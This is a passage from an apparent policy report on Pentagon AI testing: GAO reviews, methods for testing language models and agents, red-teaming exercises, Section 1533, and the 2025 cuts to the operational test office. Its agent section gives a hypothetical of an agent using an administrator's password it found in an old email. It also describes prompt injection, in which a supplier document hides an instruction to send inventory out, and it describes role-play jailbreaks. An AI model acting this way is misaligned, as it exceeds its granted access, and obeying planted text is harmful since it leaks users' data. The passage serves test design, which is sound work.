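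The replies were less positive than they look in the table. The Air Force agreed with all three of its recommendations, but in support of two of them it cited existing policy that GAO had already found inadequate. The department said its test offices could not require early advice from testers until the acquisition office changed its rules, and the Navy also wanted to wait for that office. Much therefore depends on one recommendation to the acquisition office. The office accepted it, but it had also accepted related GAO recommendations in 2022 and had not carried them out by February 2025.

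The Navy rejected user agreements because its policy already directs programmes to consult fleet operators about the tasks and conditions for a test. GAO replied that such consultation is not the same as a continuing agreement. The difference matters for a learned component such as a ship detector. Sailors consulted at the start can specify which ships it must recognise, but they won't know how they will react to its false alarms until they have used it.

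The department reasonably asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of the changes, but GAO left that to the department. Repeated testing may save money by finding faults early, but it also needs testers, ranges and contractor data for longer.

GAO's review also shows that advice on AI is far ahead of binding policy. GAO found that the developmental test office's idea of testing as a continuum was not in department policy and that programmes had not adopted it. The office had drafted a policy that would change this. The Army and Air Force also had drafts. The Army's was to replace a 2018 policy that predates the current acquisition routes.

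### Finding the AI in the first place

Testers can apply AI guidance only if they know that a system contains AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns of "hidden AI" that neither testers nor users know about. It proposes that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing or maintenance problems.

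The think tank would identify such systems by their characteristics rather than by a broad definition of AI. For example, a programme might get extra scrutiny if its software learned its behaviour from data or made decisions that were hard to explain. This approach seems better than listing kinds of machine learning, as the 2024 manual does. It would cover the X-62A's agents but not older autopilots that testers already understand.

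CNAS also wants the offices responsible for ethical AI to make their principles measurable. For "equitable", they could limit how much a detector's error rate differs between kinds of civilian vehicle. Shared case studies would help testers learn from each other, and with shared, validated simulation tools, each programme would not have to build its own.

Under another proposal, testers, operators and programme offices would keep revising their measures of performance as they learn more, as commercial developers do. But a programme office could use a revision to drop a measure that its system was failing. Testers could reduce that risk by continuing to report the old measure alongside the new one.

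The most practical proposal may be to change the safety rules for tests, many of which exist to protect a crew. If a drone crashes on an empty range, the Air Force loses an aircraft but not a pilot, so testers could accept more risk and learn more about how the drone fails. They would still have to protect people on the ground, and a programme with only four prototypes might be as cautious as before.

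### Has the guidance changed any result?

The X-62A dogfights took place more than a year before the 2024 manual. The later flights were research, not operational tests of an aircraft the Air Force was about to buy. GAO compared policies and plans rather than test results from before and after the new guidance. These public sources therefore don't show whether the guidance has changed the outcome of any test.

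A fairly simple case would be better evidence that the guidance makes a difference. For example, testers might add winter flights because a data card lists no photographs of snow, and then find that the detector fails in snow. The operational test director's annual reports would be a natural place to publish such a case. They have become much less accessible, although POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has archived copies.

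The number of possible cases is growing. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Many probably do not need an operational test, and some may be small office tools. For those that help troops find or attack targets, even a short public note on what testers changed because of the manual and what they then found would be more informative than another plan.

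## How are generative models and AI agents tested?

In December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the US military generative AI from companies such as Google and xAI. He later promised leading models on "every unclassified and classified network" in the department, as Kraus (2026) reported in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Many generative models are large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI, so operational testers have no department-wide procedures for testing it, even though many staff can already use it.

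Extending the manual to these models would require changing its methods as well as deleting the exclusion. The current methods suit a model that performs one task, has a right answer for each input and is finished when the developer delivers it.

### Answers without an answer key

A tester can mark each of a vehicle detector's answers right or wrong, but a language model could condense a 40-page patrol report into many different acceptable paragraphs. Comparing the model's words with an officer's summary works badly because "The bridge is open to trucks" and "The bridge is not open to trucks" have almost identical wording, while "Heavy vehicles can cross" shares no words with the first sentence but means much the same.

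A checklist works better. An officer lists ten facts that the reader needs, and testers check whether the summary includes them. If the summary makes nine statements, and eight match the list while one is made up, its recall is 80% (eight of ten facts) and its precision is 89% (eight of nine statements). But an officer has to write a new list for every report.

Plans and advice are harder to reduce to a checklist, so testers often ask people to judge them. Suppose two officers each review 200 plans and each accept 80%. They agree on 76% of the plans, which sounds respectable, but two people who accepted 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

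(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

That is low. The officers probably disagree about what makes a good plan, and the testers should write clearer grading rules before drawing conclusions about the model.

A second language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but people still have to grade a sample by hand to find how often the model rejects good answers and accepts bad ones. Suppose it accepts 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, and accepts 90% of all the answers in a test. If *p* is the true share of good answers, then 0.98*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.90, so *p* is about 86%.

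Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. If a model answers a particular question dangerously 2% of the time, a tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Testers would have to ask it about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer.

### No fixed job and no fixed version

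The drone's testers could list eight conditions that affect the detector, but nobody can write such a list for a chatbot because users can type anything. A supply sergeant may use the chatbot to draft emails while a planner uses it to compare convoy routes, and a good score on drafting emails is weak evidence that it compares routes well.

Testers can test a model for some uses, but staff on an open platform will find others. Testers can sample real questions each month and count how many fall within a tested use. If only 40% do, the test results do not apply to most of the questions staff ask.

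The 2024 manual's ban on overlap between training data and withheld test data is also hard to enforce. A vendor may have trained its model on much of the public internet, including published test questions and answers, and is unlikely to hand over all that data for checking. Testers can avoid most of the overlap by writing new questions or using documents that have never been public.

The Army can keep the version of the drone's detector that it tested, but a vendor that runs a language model on its own servers can replace the model overnight. The vendor can also keep the same model but change the hidden instructions that precede each conversation or the filters that block some answers. Testers can catch some of these changes by regularly asking the same 500 questions. If the model refused 4% of them in March and 9% in April, the difference would be more than three standard errors, which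 is unlikely to happen by chance.

### When the model can act

An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it search files, send messages or run programs over many steps with little human input. Rare errors can add up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step job about 82% of the time and a 50-step job about 61% of the time. Good agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so testers need to run whole jobs rather than calculate the success rate from single steps.

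Testers also need to check how the agent did the job. An agent ordering spare parts for a battalion might place a perfect order but use an administrator's password that it found in an old email. Testers would learn this only from a record of its actions. They should also test whether the agent can be tricked, for example by giving it a supplier's document with a hidden instruction to forward the battalion's inventory to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works when the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

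Tests like these usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can delete a database without harming anyone. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defense policy, ordered a task force to promote sandboxes across the department for testing, training and experiments. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, welcome the attention to training but note that the law does not directly address how successful experiments should move into real use. That step is especially risky for an agent, which may get access to real passwords and files for the first time.

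### Two hundred clinicians against three chatbots

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. One common method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the department's required AI security policy must address jailbreaks, data poisoning and unauthorised access.

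The CDAO has published some advice on generative AI, including a responsible AI toolkit in December 2024. It has also tried crowdsourced red-teaming, in which many people probe a model at once. In early 2024, the office offered the public cash prizes for finding bias in a chatbot.

A later exercise, which the department announced in January 2025, dealt with military medicine. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran it with the Defense Health Agency and the programme office for military health records. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the CDAO planned to use to build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for future products.

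The participants were well chosen, because a doctor can spot a plausible but wrong dose that a computer security specialist would miss. The result is a weak measurement, though. Participants averaged about four findings each, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts, and the total does not separate trivial findings from ones that could kill a patient.

Two red teams that work separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed. If one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 different faults, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

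### A harness for classified networks

Gathering 200 clinicians for every new model would be slow and expensive. In early 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to help automate more of the testing. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes the request, named MYSTIC DEPOT. Its two parts were a method for building benchmarks and an evaluation harness, which is software that runs any vendor's model through the tests and scores it.

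The benchmark method has to cover every step from finding out what users need to keeping the tests up to date. For a benchmark on planning fuel deliveries, the builders would first ask logistics officers what makes a good plan. They would then divide the job into tasks, such as estimating demand and choosing routes, and write the inputs and scoring rules. Officers would do the same tasks to provide a human baseline. The builders would also need to check that high scores reflect planning skill and make the benchmark hard to game, for example by keeping vendors from training on the questions.

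The harness has to run on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It should also simulate the poor connections that units have in combat, run automated attacks on models, and evaluate new models as they arrive. The government wanted to use it in many programmes, much as programmes with image models use the CDAO's JATIC libraries.

One of the more useful requirements is for experts to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Here are some invented results for checking 100 cargo manifests:

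| Who does the checking | Time | Serious errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 5 hours | 4 |
| Model alone | 2 minutes | 9 |
| Officer with the model | 1 hour | 7 |

The officer works five times as fast with the model as without it but misses more errors, perhaps from trusting the model too much. A benchmark score for the model would not show this. The extra speed may still be worth the additional missed errors for blankets, but probably not for ammunition.

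Companies had until 24 March to respond. The request is good evidence of what the government lacked, but it doesn't show that any company could supply it. The benchmarks will probably be harder to get than the software, because creating them takes many hours from experienced officers and analysts who have other work to do.

### What Section 1533 requires

The most detailed legal requirement for testing these models is Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the Secretary to create a cross-functional team, drawn from several offices, under the head of the CDAO. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models the department already uses, and guidelines for models it might use later. It must also match the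 level of assessment to the risk of each use and create a process for approving uses.

The framework has to include:

- performance standards and test procedures
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validating models
- requirements for documenting how developers built a model
- compliance with ethical principles
- security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services
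- procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments

Unlike the 2024 manual, Section 1533 does not exclude generative AI. It sets no minimum scores. Basumallik and colleagues see some sense in that because Congress would find it hard to update a score fixed in law, but they criticise undefined terms such as "governance structures". The section also doesn't require any particular action if a system does badly, whereas the law on conventional operational testing bars full-rate production until the director has reported.

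The team's membership is a further weakness. The required members include the services' acquisition chiefs, many chief information officers, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing. The list omits the officials with the strongest claim to independence, the operational test director and the services' operational test agencies, although the Secretary may add them. Their omission matters because the assessment effort is led by an office whose main job is to spread AI through the department.

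The Secretary must also name "functional leads" for AI in particular areas of work, based on their expertise, ability to set standards, and "equities in the functional area", which roughly means a stake in it. That stake helps an organisation understand what users need, but also gives it a reason to approve a tool it wants. The CDAO is the lead for business systems and must provide guidance on commercial models.

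### Which systems count as major?

The department has to assess every "major" AI system under the framework. A system is major if it meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would have serious adverse effects. It must have at least 500 users in the department a year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, such as human resources. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt.

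The third condition excludes very little, so the number of users will often decide whether a system qualifies. A chatbot that helps 20,000 staff with personnel records would probably qualify, but a model that recommends targets to 60 planners at one headquarters would not, however serious its mistakes. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in some of the most consequential uses, may have only a few users.

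"User" is also undefined. If 60 planners operate a model and 800 officers read its reports, the model meets the threshold only if readers count as users. The simplest improvement would be to drop the threshold for systems that influence the use of force. The team could do much of this without a new law, because its guidelines can cover models outside the definition.

### Did the team start on time?

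The law sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after naming a successor by 30 June |

It is unclear whether the department met the first deadline. There appears to be no public confirmation that the team exists, although the law did not require an announcement. The department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, so missing a deadline also delays the briefing.

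Information is just as scarce about the AI Futures Steering Committee, which the same act required the department to set up by 1 April to plan for more advanced AI. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public information on whether the department met that deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the plans.

The later deadlines are slow for this technology. A vendor that releases a new model every three months would release about six between the law's passage and the framework's deadline, and two more before the first assessments are due. The law does not explicitly require a new assessment when the model changes. The team could fill that gap by using the framework's time periods for validating models to make an assessment expire after, say, six months or a change of version.

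Kraus doubts that the department will apply the framework as cautiously as the text suggests, because the department's January 2026 AI strategy accepts more risk in return for speed. The team's purpose under the law includes enabling "rapid development or procurement", so it could reasonably claim that Congress asked for a light assessment.

### Thirty days from release to use

The following year's defence bill could shorten the time for testing much further. In May 2026, a House subcommittee published its proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One would have the CDAO create a framework that aims to put AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

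The proposal calls for adversarial testing and for a registry of each system's versions, performance and security status. It would save time partly by reusing paperwork from earlier approvals, and it does not waive any test requirement. It applies only to central platforms such as GenAI.mil, so it would not cover a model built into a single weapon.

Thirty days is enough for automated benchmarks, which can take hours, but leaves little time for trials with troops. If security review and approval take 20 days, testers have 10 left to recruit users, run the trial and analyse the results. They could start earlier if vendors gave them models before release. The CDAO would have to report each year on progress towards the 30-day goal but not on how often the new models failed, so it would tend to concentrate on speed.

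### Learning from failures in use

A second proposal would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. These would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses. Staff and contractors would also report weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A designated official would sort the reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. In the most serious cases, the system could stay in operational use only after someone confirmed that any planned fixes were in place.

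Incident reports can reveal rare failures that tests are likely to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, a test with 300 questions has only a 3% chance of showing it. At 100,000 uses a day, it would happen about ten times daily. But users can report only what they notice, and a false statement in fluent prose is easy to miss. The number of reports would also depend on how willing people are to make them, so a rise wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had become worse.

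The subcommittee's text would address some of these problems. It would protect people from retaliation if they report in good faith, and would help investigators get the logs and model information they need. Congress would receive an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents and the main trends. The report would be more useful to outsiders if the department also published it and included the number of uses, so that they could calculate incident rates.

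A third proposal would make the department update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year and extend its rules to AI that materially influences decisions about force. Such AI could include a language model that helps plan a strike, even if it never controls a weapon. The new rules would have to match operational testing to the risk of the mission and set procedures for fielding systems quickly after their software, models or data change.

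None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach its bill to a disputed measure on voter identification. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The subcommittee's wording may therefore change or be dropped before a final vote.

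### Can the Pentagon rely on another agency's tests?

If the department wants new models within weeks, it will have reason to use assessments that others have already done. Section 1533 allows it to use those done by other federal agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates commercial models, is an obvious candidate. The intelligence agencies are another possible source, because the same act orders policies on testing standards for their common uses of AI. Section 1533 does not mention assessments by private evaluators or foreign government institutes.

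Agencies have the strongest reason to share testing when looking for faults in the model itself. A jailbreak that works on a model at the Commerce Department will probably work on the same model at the Pentagon, so there is little point in paying two teams to find it. FedRAMP already lets agencies reuse security reviews of cloud services. Sharing would also make better use of the few people who can test advanced models well. An outside agency's assessment may be more independent than the CDAO's because the agency has no Pentagon programme to protect.

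Sharing test results can also save money on mission tests. If 20 models are available and a trial with troops costs $200,000 per model, testing them all would cost $4 million. Using other agencies' results to choose the five most promising would cut that to $1 million, at the risk of dropping the model that would have done best with troops.

The argument for mission-specific tests is that usefulness depends on much more than the model. Suppose a civilian agency finds that a model answers 92% of general medical questions correctly. An Army medic might ask it about blast injuries when evacuation is a day away and the connection keeps dropping. The medic may also have to act within seconds, without checking the answer. The civilian score doesn't measure how useful the model would be under these conditions.

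This objection is convincing for tests of performance but less so for tests of security and general safety. A sensible framework would accept outside results on jailbreaks, leaks of private data and similar faults, but require the department to run its own test of each high-risk use. Testers should still treat the outside security results with care, because a model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can send messages or delete files. An outside assessment should identify the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions and the tools it could use, so that the Pentagon's testers can check whether they have the same system.

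## Do the testers have the authority and staff to apply the guidance?

If the Army drone's test plan includes too few flights in snow, someone has to notice and refuse to approve it. The operational test director can still legally reject such a plan for programmes on the oversight list, but now has far fewer people to read the plans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished most of the office's civilian posts in May 2025, less than six months after the office issued its AI manual.

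### The order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth gave the order in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page memo. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. The office would carry out only the duties the law gives it, with 15 military staff and 30 civilians, at most one of them from the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career officials.

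Civilians on loan from the military services returned to them, and the office's senior leaders went on leave. Everyone else who did not get one of the 30 posts had to receive a dismissal notice within seven days. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over the director's duties.

The memo also ended contracts for outside staff within seven days. After 60 days the office could ask for some contractors back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. One contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that analysed tests for the director and managed the department's raw test data. According to GAO's June 2026 review of the reorganisation, stopping work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. During that time the remaining action officers, who each follow particular programmes, were taking over work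 from colleagues who had left. An action officer who takes over the drone programme needs the old test results to tell whether a retrained detector has become worse at anything.

Hegseth estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. Even if each of the 96 abolished posts had cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save only $24 million, so most of the savings would have to come from contracts and other spending. A former senior defense official complained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* that Hegseth had not explained who did the study, why the office should keep exactly 30 civilians or how he had calculated the savings. Quade later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had taken part in the internal review.

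### From 126 posts to 30, then 45

Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians were working there. The cut to 30 removed 76% of the authorised posts and between 63% and 72% of the working staff, depending on which count is used.

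The office sent out six rounds of dismissal notices between June and October 2025, as Military Times (2026) reported, until a temporary funding law paused such dismissals across the government. By then it had also begun to regain posts. GAO published these figures for authorised civilian posts:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
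| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The June and January columns add up to the totals that GAO and Military Times give, but the May column is 37 short of 126. The missing posts may have belonged to units that no longer exist.

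The recovery has been uneven. The cyber area is almost back to its old size, but the land area, which would probably handle the Army drone, has about a quarter of its former posts. Action officers told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also had less secure workspace for classified programmes.

The senior officials who left had given the office some influence in disputes with the services. Its deputy directors had a standing roughly equal to that of a two-star general. According to Military Times, the office gave the deputies' roles to lower-grade action officers, who had no supervisory authority and kept their existing jobs. These officers can still tell a general that a test plan is inadequate, but their lower grade may make it harder to get a meeting. The current director told GAO about trying to turn these roles into senior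 supervisory posts.

### What happened to the AI specialists?

The reorganisation abolished two directorates. Military Times reported that one of them covered strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, so any specialists in AI testing most likely worked there. There appears to be no public record of how many such specialists the office had, how many it dismissed or whether any moved to another area. Action officers described a specific shortage of expertise to GAO, but it was in electronic warfare, not AI.

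Still, the loss of a central policy group matters more for AI than for most subjects, because someone has to follow the research and write the procedures that the 2024 manual still lacks, such as those for generative AI. An action officer who oversees several ships is unlikely to have the time. GAO found that the office had created a technical director post. The director could share advice on AI across the warfare areas, but one person could not review every model closely.

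The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop saw a risk that the cuts might lead the services to take shortcuts in testing AI and autonomous systems, or might slow programmes down. The order was meant to speed up fielding, but the director must still approve the test plans of major programmes, and with fewer people to read them, each plan may wait longer.

Frequent retraining adds to the workload. Suppose an action officer oversees six programmes and each updates its model once a month. The officer then has to decide which of 72 new versions a year need new test flights. The officer could leave most of these decisions to the service testers, but would then rely on their judgement in the cases where the manual gives the least detail.

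### Why the oversight list shrank

The oversight list contained between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. This 35% drop was much smaller than the cut in staff. Counting administrative staff, there were about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the order and nearly four in January 2026.

Other published counts differ. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported a fall from 251 programmes to 152, and POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* also counted 99 fewer. The office updates the list at irregular intervals, so the counts may come from different dates. In all of these counts, the reduction is between 90 and 100 programmes.

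Programmes also left the oversight list for reasons other than staff shortages. GAO found that some had finished testing, some had ended early, some had merged with others, and some no longer needed oversight in the office's judgement. The first three reasons are harmless. The last could mean that a programme had become low-risk, or that the office no longer had the staff to oversee it. Neither Military Times nor Breaking Defense gives a number for each reason, so we can't tell how much oversight the office gave up because of the cuts. But the list had been fairly stable for four years, so it seems unlikely that so many programmes would have happened to finish or merge in the year of the reorganisation.

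If the Army drone were a smaller programme and were removed from the oversight list, the 2024 manual would still apply to it and the Army's own test agency would still run the test. But nobody outside the Army would have to approve the test strategy, or would be likely to notice if the Army had not used the withheld images. The director no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's new XM7 rifle, a conventional weapon and the best-known programme to lose this oversight.

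The larger gap is in the middle tier of acquisition, the fast route for prototypes. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The office presumably chooses the riskiest efforts, so its list should include more of those with serious hidden faults than a random 15 would. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live fire tests, but GAO did not report a case in which a service had done so.

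GAO also credited the changes with streamlining some of the office's processes, but its summary does not list those processes. It would be useful to know, for example, whether the office now approves test plans faster.

### What Congress asked for

Congress responded with Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which created the new duty to request enough money for the office. According to the lawmakers' letter published by Senator Warren's office, the section also calls for enough money for contracts with federally funded research centres, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses.

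Section 904 gives the office limited protection because it covers the Secretary's budget request, and the Secretary can argue that a small amount is "sufficient". The lawmakers wrote that GAO's audit showed the department was not meeting these requirements. The audit is good evidence that the office is short of staff but only indirect evidence about the budget request. A legal minimum for the number of staff would be easier to enforce but harder to adjust.

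In the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its work. The office had not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent their letter to Hegseth on 12 August 2026, with 26 questions and a deadline of 26 August. They asked for the studies behind the cuts and the savings estimate, and for the criteria for removing programmes from the list. They also asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programmes to remove. If the services did, they would have influenced which of their own programmes avoided outside scrutiny. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

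### Twenty-five years of reports go offline

The letter also covered the office's annual reports. The office removed the links to them on 30 July 2026, according to POGO, and readers now need a Common Access Card, which the department issues to its staff and some contractors. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing a Bloomberg story, reported that the director, Amy Henninger, had ordered the removal. On 17 August POGO could still open the files on the department's website if it knew their addresses.

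The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". According to Terrill, a defense official gave a more specific reason, the fear that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable, because a language model could read 25 years of reports in minutes and list every known problem with a given radar, which would once have taken an analyst weeks.

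But it is a weak reason to hide reports that have been public for years, since any serious adversary could already have copied them. It makes more sense for future reports, but the director can put sensitive findings in a classified version, and section 139 requires that the unclassified version have no distribution controls. POGO points to a second law, which requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. If POGO's reading is right, the removal is illegal, although no court appears to have ruled on it.

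The loss comes at a bad time for AI-enabled systems, because the first operational tests planned entirely under the 2024 manual should be producing results about now. Outside researchers may never see those results, and contractors on other programmes may lose useful examples if their staff do not have the card.

### The CDAO gets a new boss

In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes the earlier arrangement as a sign of the priority the department had given the CDAO's work.

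Some analysts warned that the move could bury AI work inside a larger organisation. But Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the department's innovation offices together under its chief technology officer had let the CDAO move faster. Both could be right, since an office can deliver software faster while having less influence over how the services test it.

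The same Under Secretary oversees the developmental test office. This should make it easier to combine the two offices' overlapping advice on AI. It also makes one official now responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for much of the guidance on checking it before operational testing.

As GAO describes it, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set new timelines for AI development and called for an "AI first" fighting force. It defined responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The department's 2022 plan had presented responsible AI as a way to build trust in the systems and so speed up their adoption. The 2026 strategy also told the department to measure how new AI affects missions, which is close to what operational testers already do. It did not repeal the 2024 manual, but a programme manager who must choose between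 a deadline in the strategy and an optional test in the manual will probably choose the deadline.

### Three people for responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 report examined the CDAO's responsible AI division. Officials said the division's job was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

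The vacancies affect testers because the 2024 manual relies on the CDAO's toolkit for specifics on the ethical principles. Testers who want to know how to judge whether a vehicle detector is "equitable" may be asking a team of three that serves the whole department. The department had reported 378 uses of AI, and officials believed it had more. The seven vacancies may not all be cuts, since the division may never have filled all ten posts.

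Some of the problems began before the current leadership took office. The department's council for resolving responsible AI problems stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. GAO linked the gap to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said working together could have helped with problems they faced during the pause. The council still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan remained unfinished.

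GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, such as the military services, about one AI project each. The projects included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Seven expected the system's outputs to be monitored continuously after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

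These answers suggest that the advice had not reached some of the projects where it matters. A tester can hardly design a test around operational risks that the programme has not identified. But ten hand-picked projects cannot show how common the problem is, and some may have been too new to have a monitoring plan. The survey ran from June to August 2025, too early to measure the effect of the CDAO's move or the January strategy.

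The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing needs. Its response to an older GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, gives some reason for doubt. The department partly agreed and planned to label AI jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money. Until it can count its AI staff, it will have trouble showing that it has enough people who can test a model.

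### How independent is each office now?

The IEEE's three kinds of independence give a way to compare the offices before and after these changes. The ratings here are judgements, not official findings:

| Office | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test director | Strong before, weaker now because it has fewer experts to form their own view | Strong in law before and after, but weaker in practice | Partial before and after, with a much smaller budget |
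| Service operational test agencies | Fairly strong before and after | Partial before, weaker now for programmes that left the oversight list | Weak before and after, because programmes pay for their own tests |
| Developmental test office | Partial before and after, because it helps to shape programmes | Partial before, slightly weaker now that the Under Secretary also leads AI adoption | Weak before and after, because it depends on an Under Secretary who also develops technology |
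| CDAO | Weak before and after, because it supplies AI as well as test advice | Partial before, weaker now that it has lost its direct line to the Deputy Secretary | Weak before and after, because leaders who want faster adoption control its resources |

The director can still choose what to examine and report to Congress without anyone's permission. But a single memo from the Secretary set the office's staff numbers, removed its senior leaders and ended its contracts. Lawmakers put the budget cut at almost 80%. The Secretary, who is also responsible for getting the drone to troops, controls the director's budget, while the drone's programme office does not. This arrangement existed before 2025, although Section 904 now places a small limit on it.

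None of these three tests measures staff size, so a director could pass all of them without enough people to review test plans. For learned components, a shortage of staff may now be the more serious problem, because experts have to examine data, model versions and field results instead of one final test.

### Duplication or a second opinion?

The Pentagon argues that the services already have professional testers, so a large central office repeats their work and slows programmes down. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, told reporters that the reorganisation removed redundancy and gave the services and combatant commands "greater trust". Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." By this reasoning, a drone that finds 70% of trucks this year may save more soldiers than one that finds 85% in three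 years.

This argument has some merit. Two organisations analyse the same test, and some removals from the list were plainly harmless. The smaller office still criticises weapons. In March 2026 it reported that there was not enough test data to show whether the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile was effective in combat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case in which a fielded weapon had an undetected problem.

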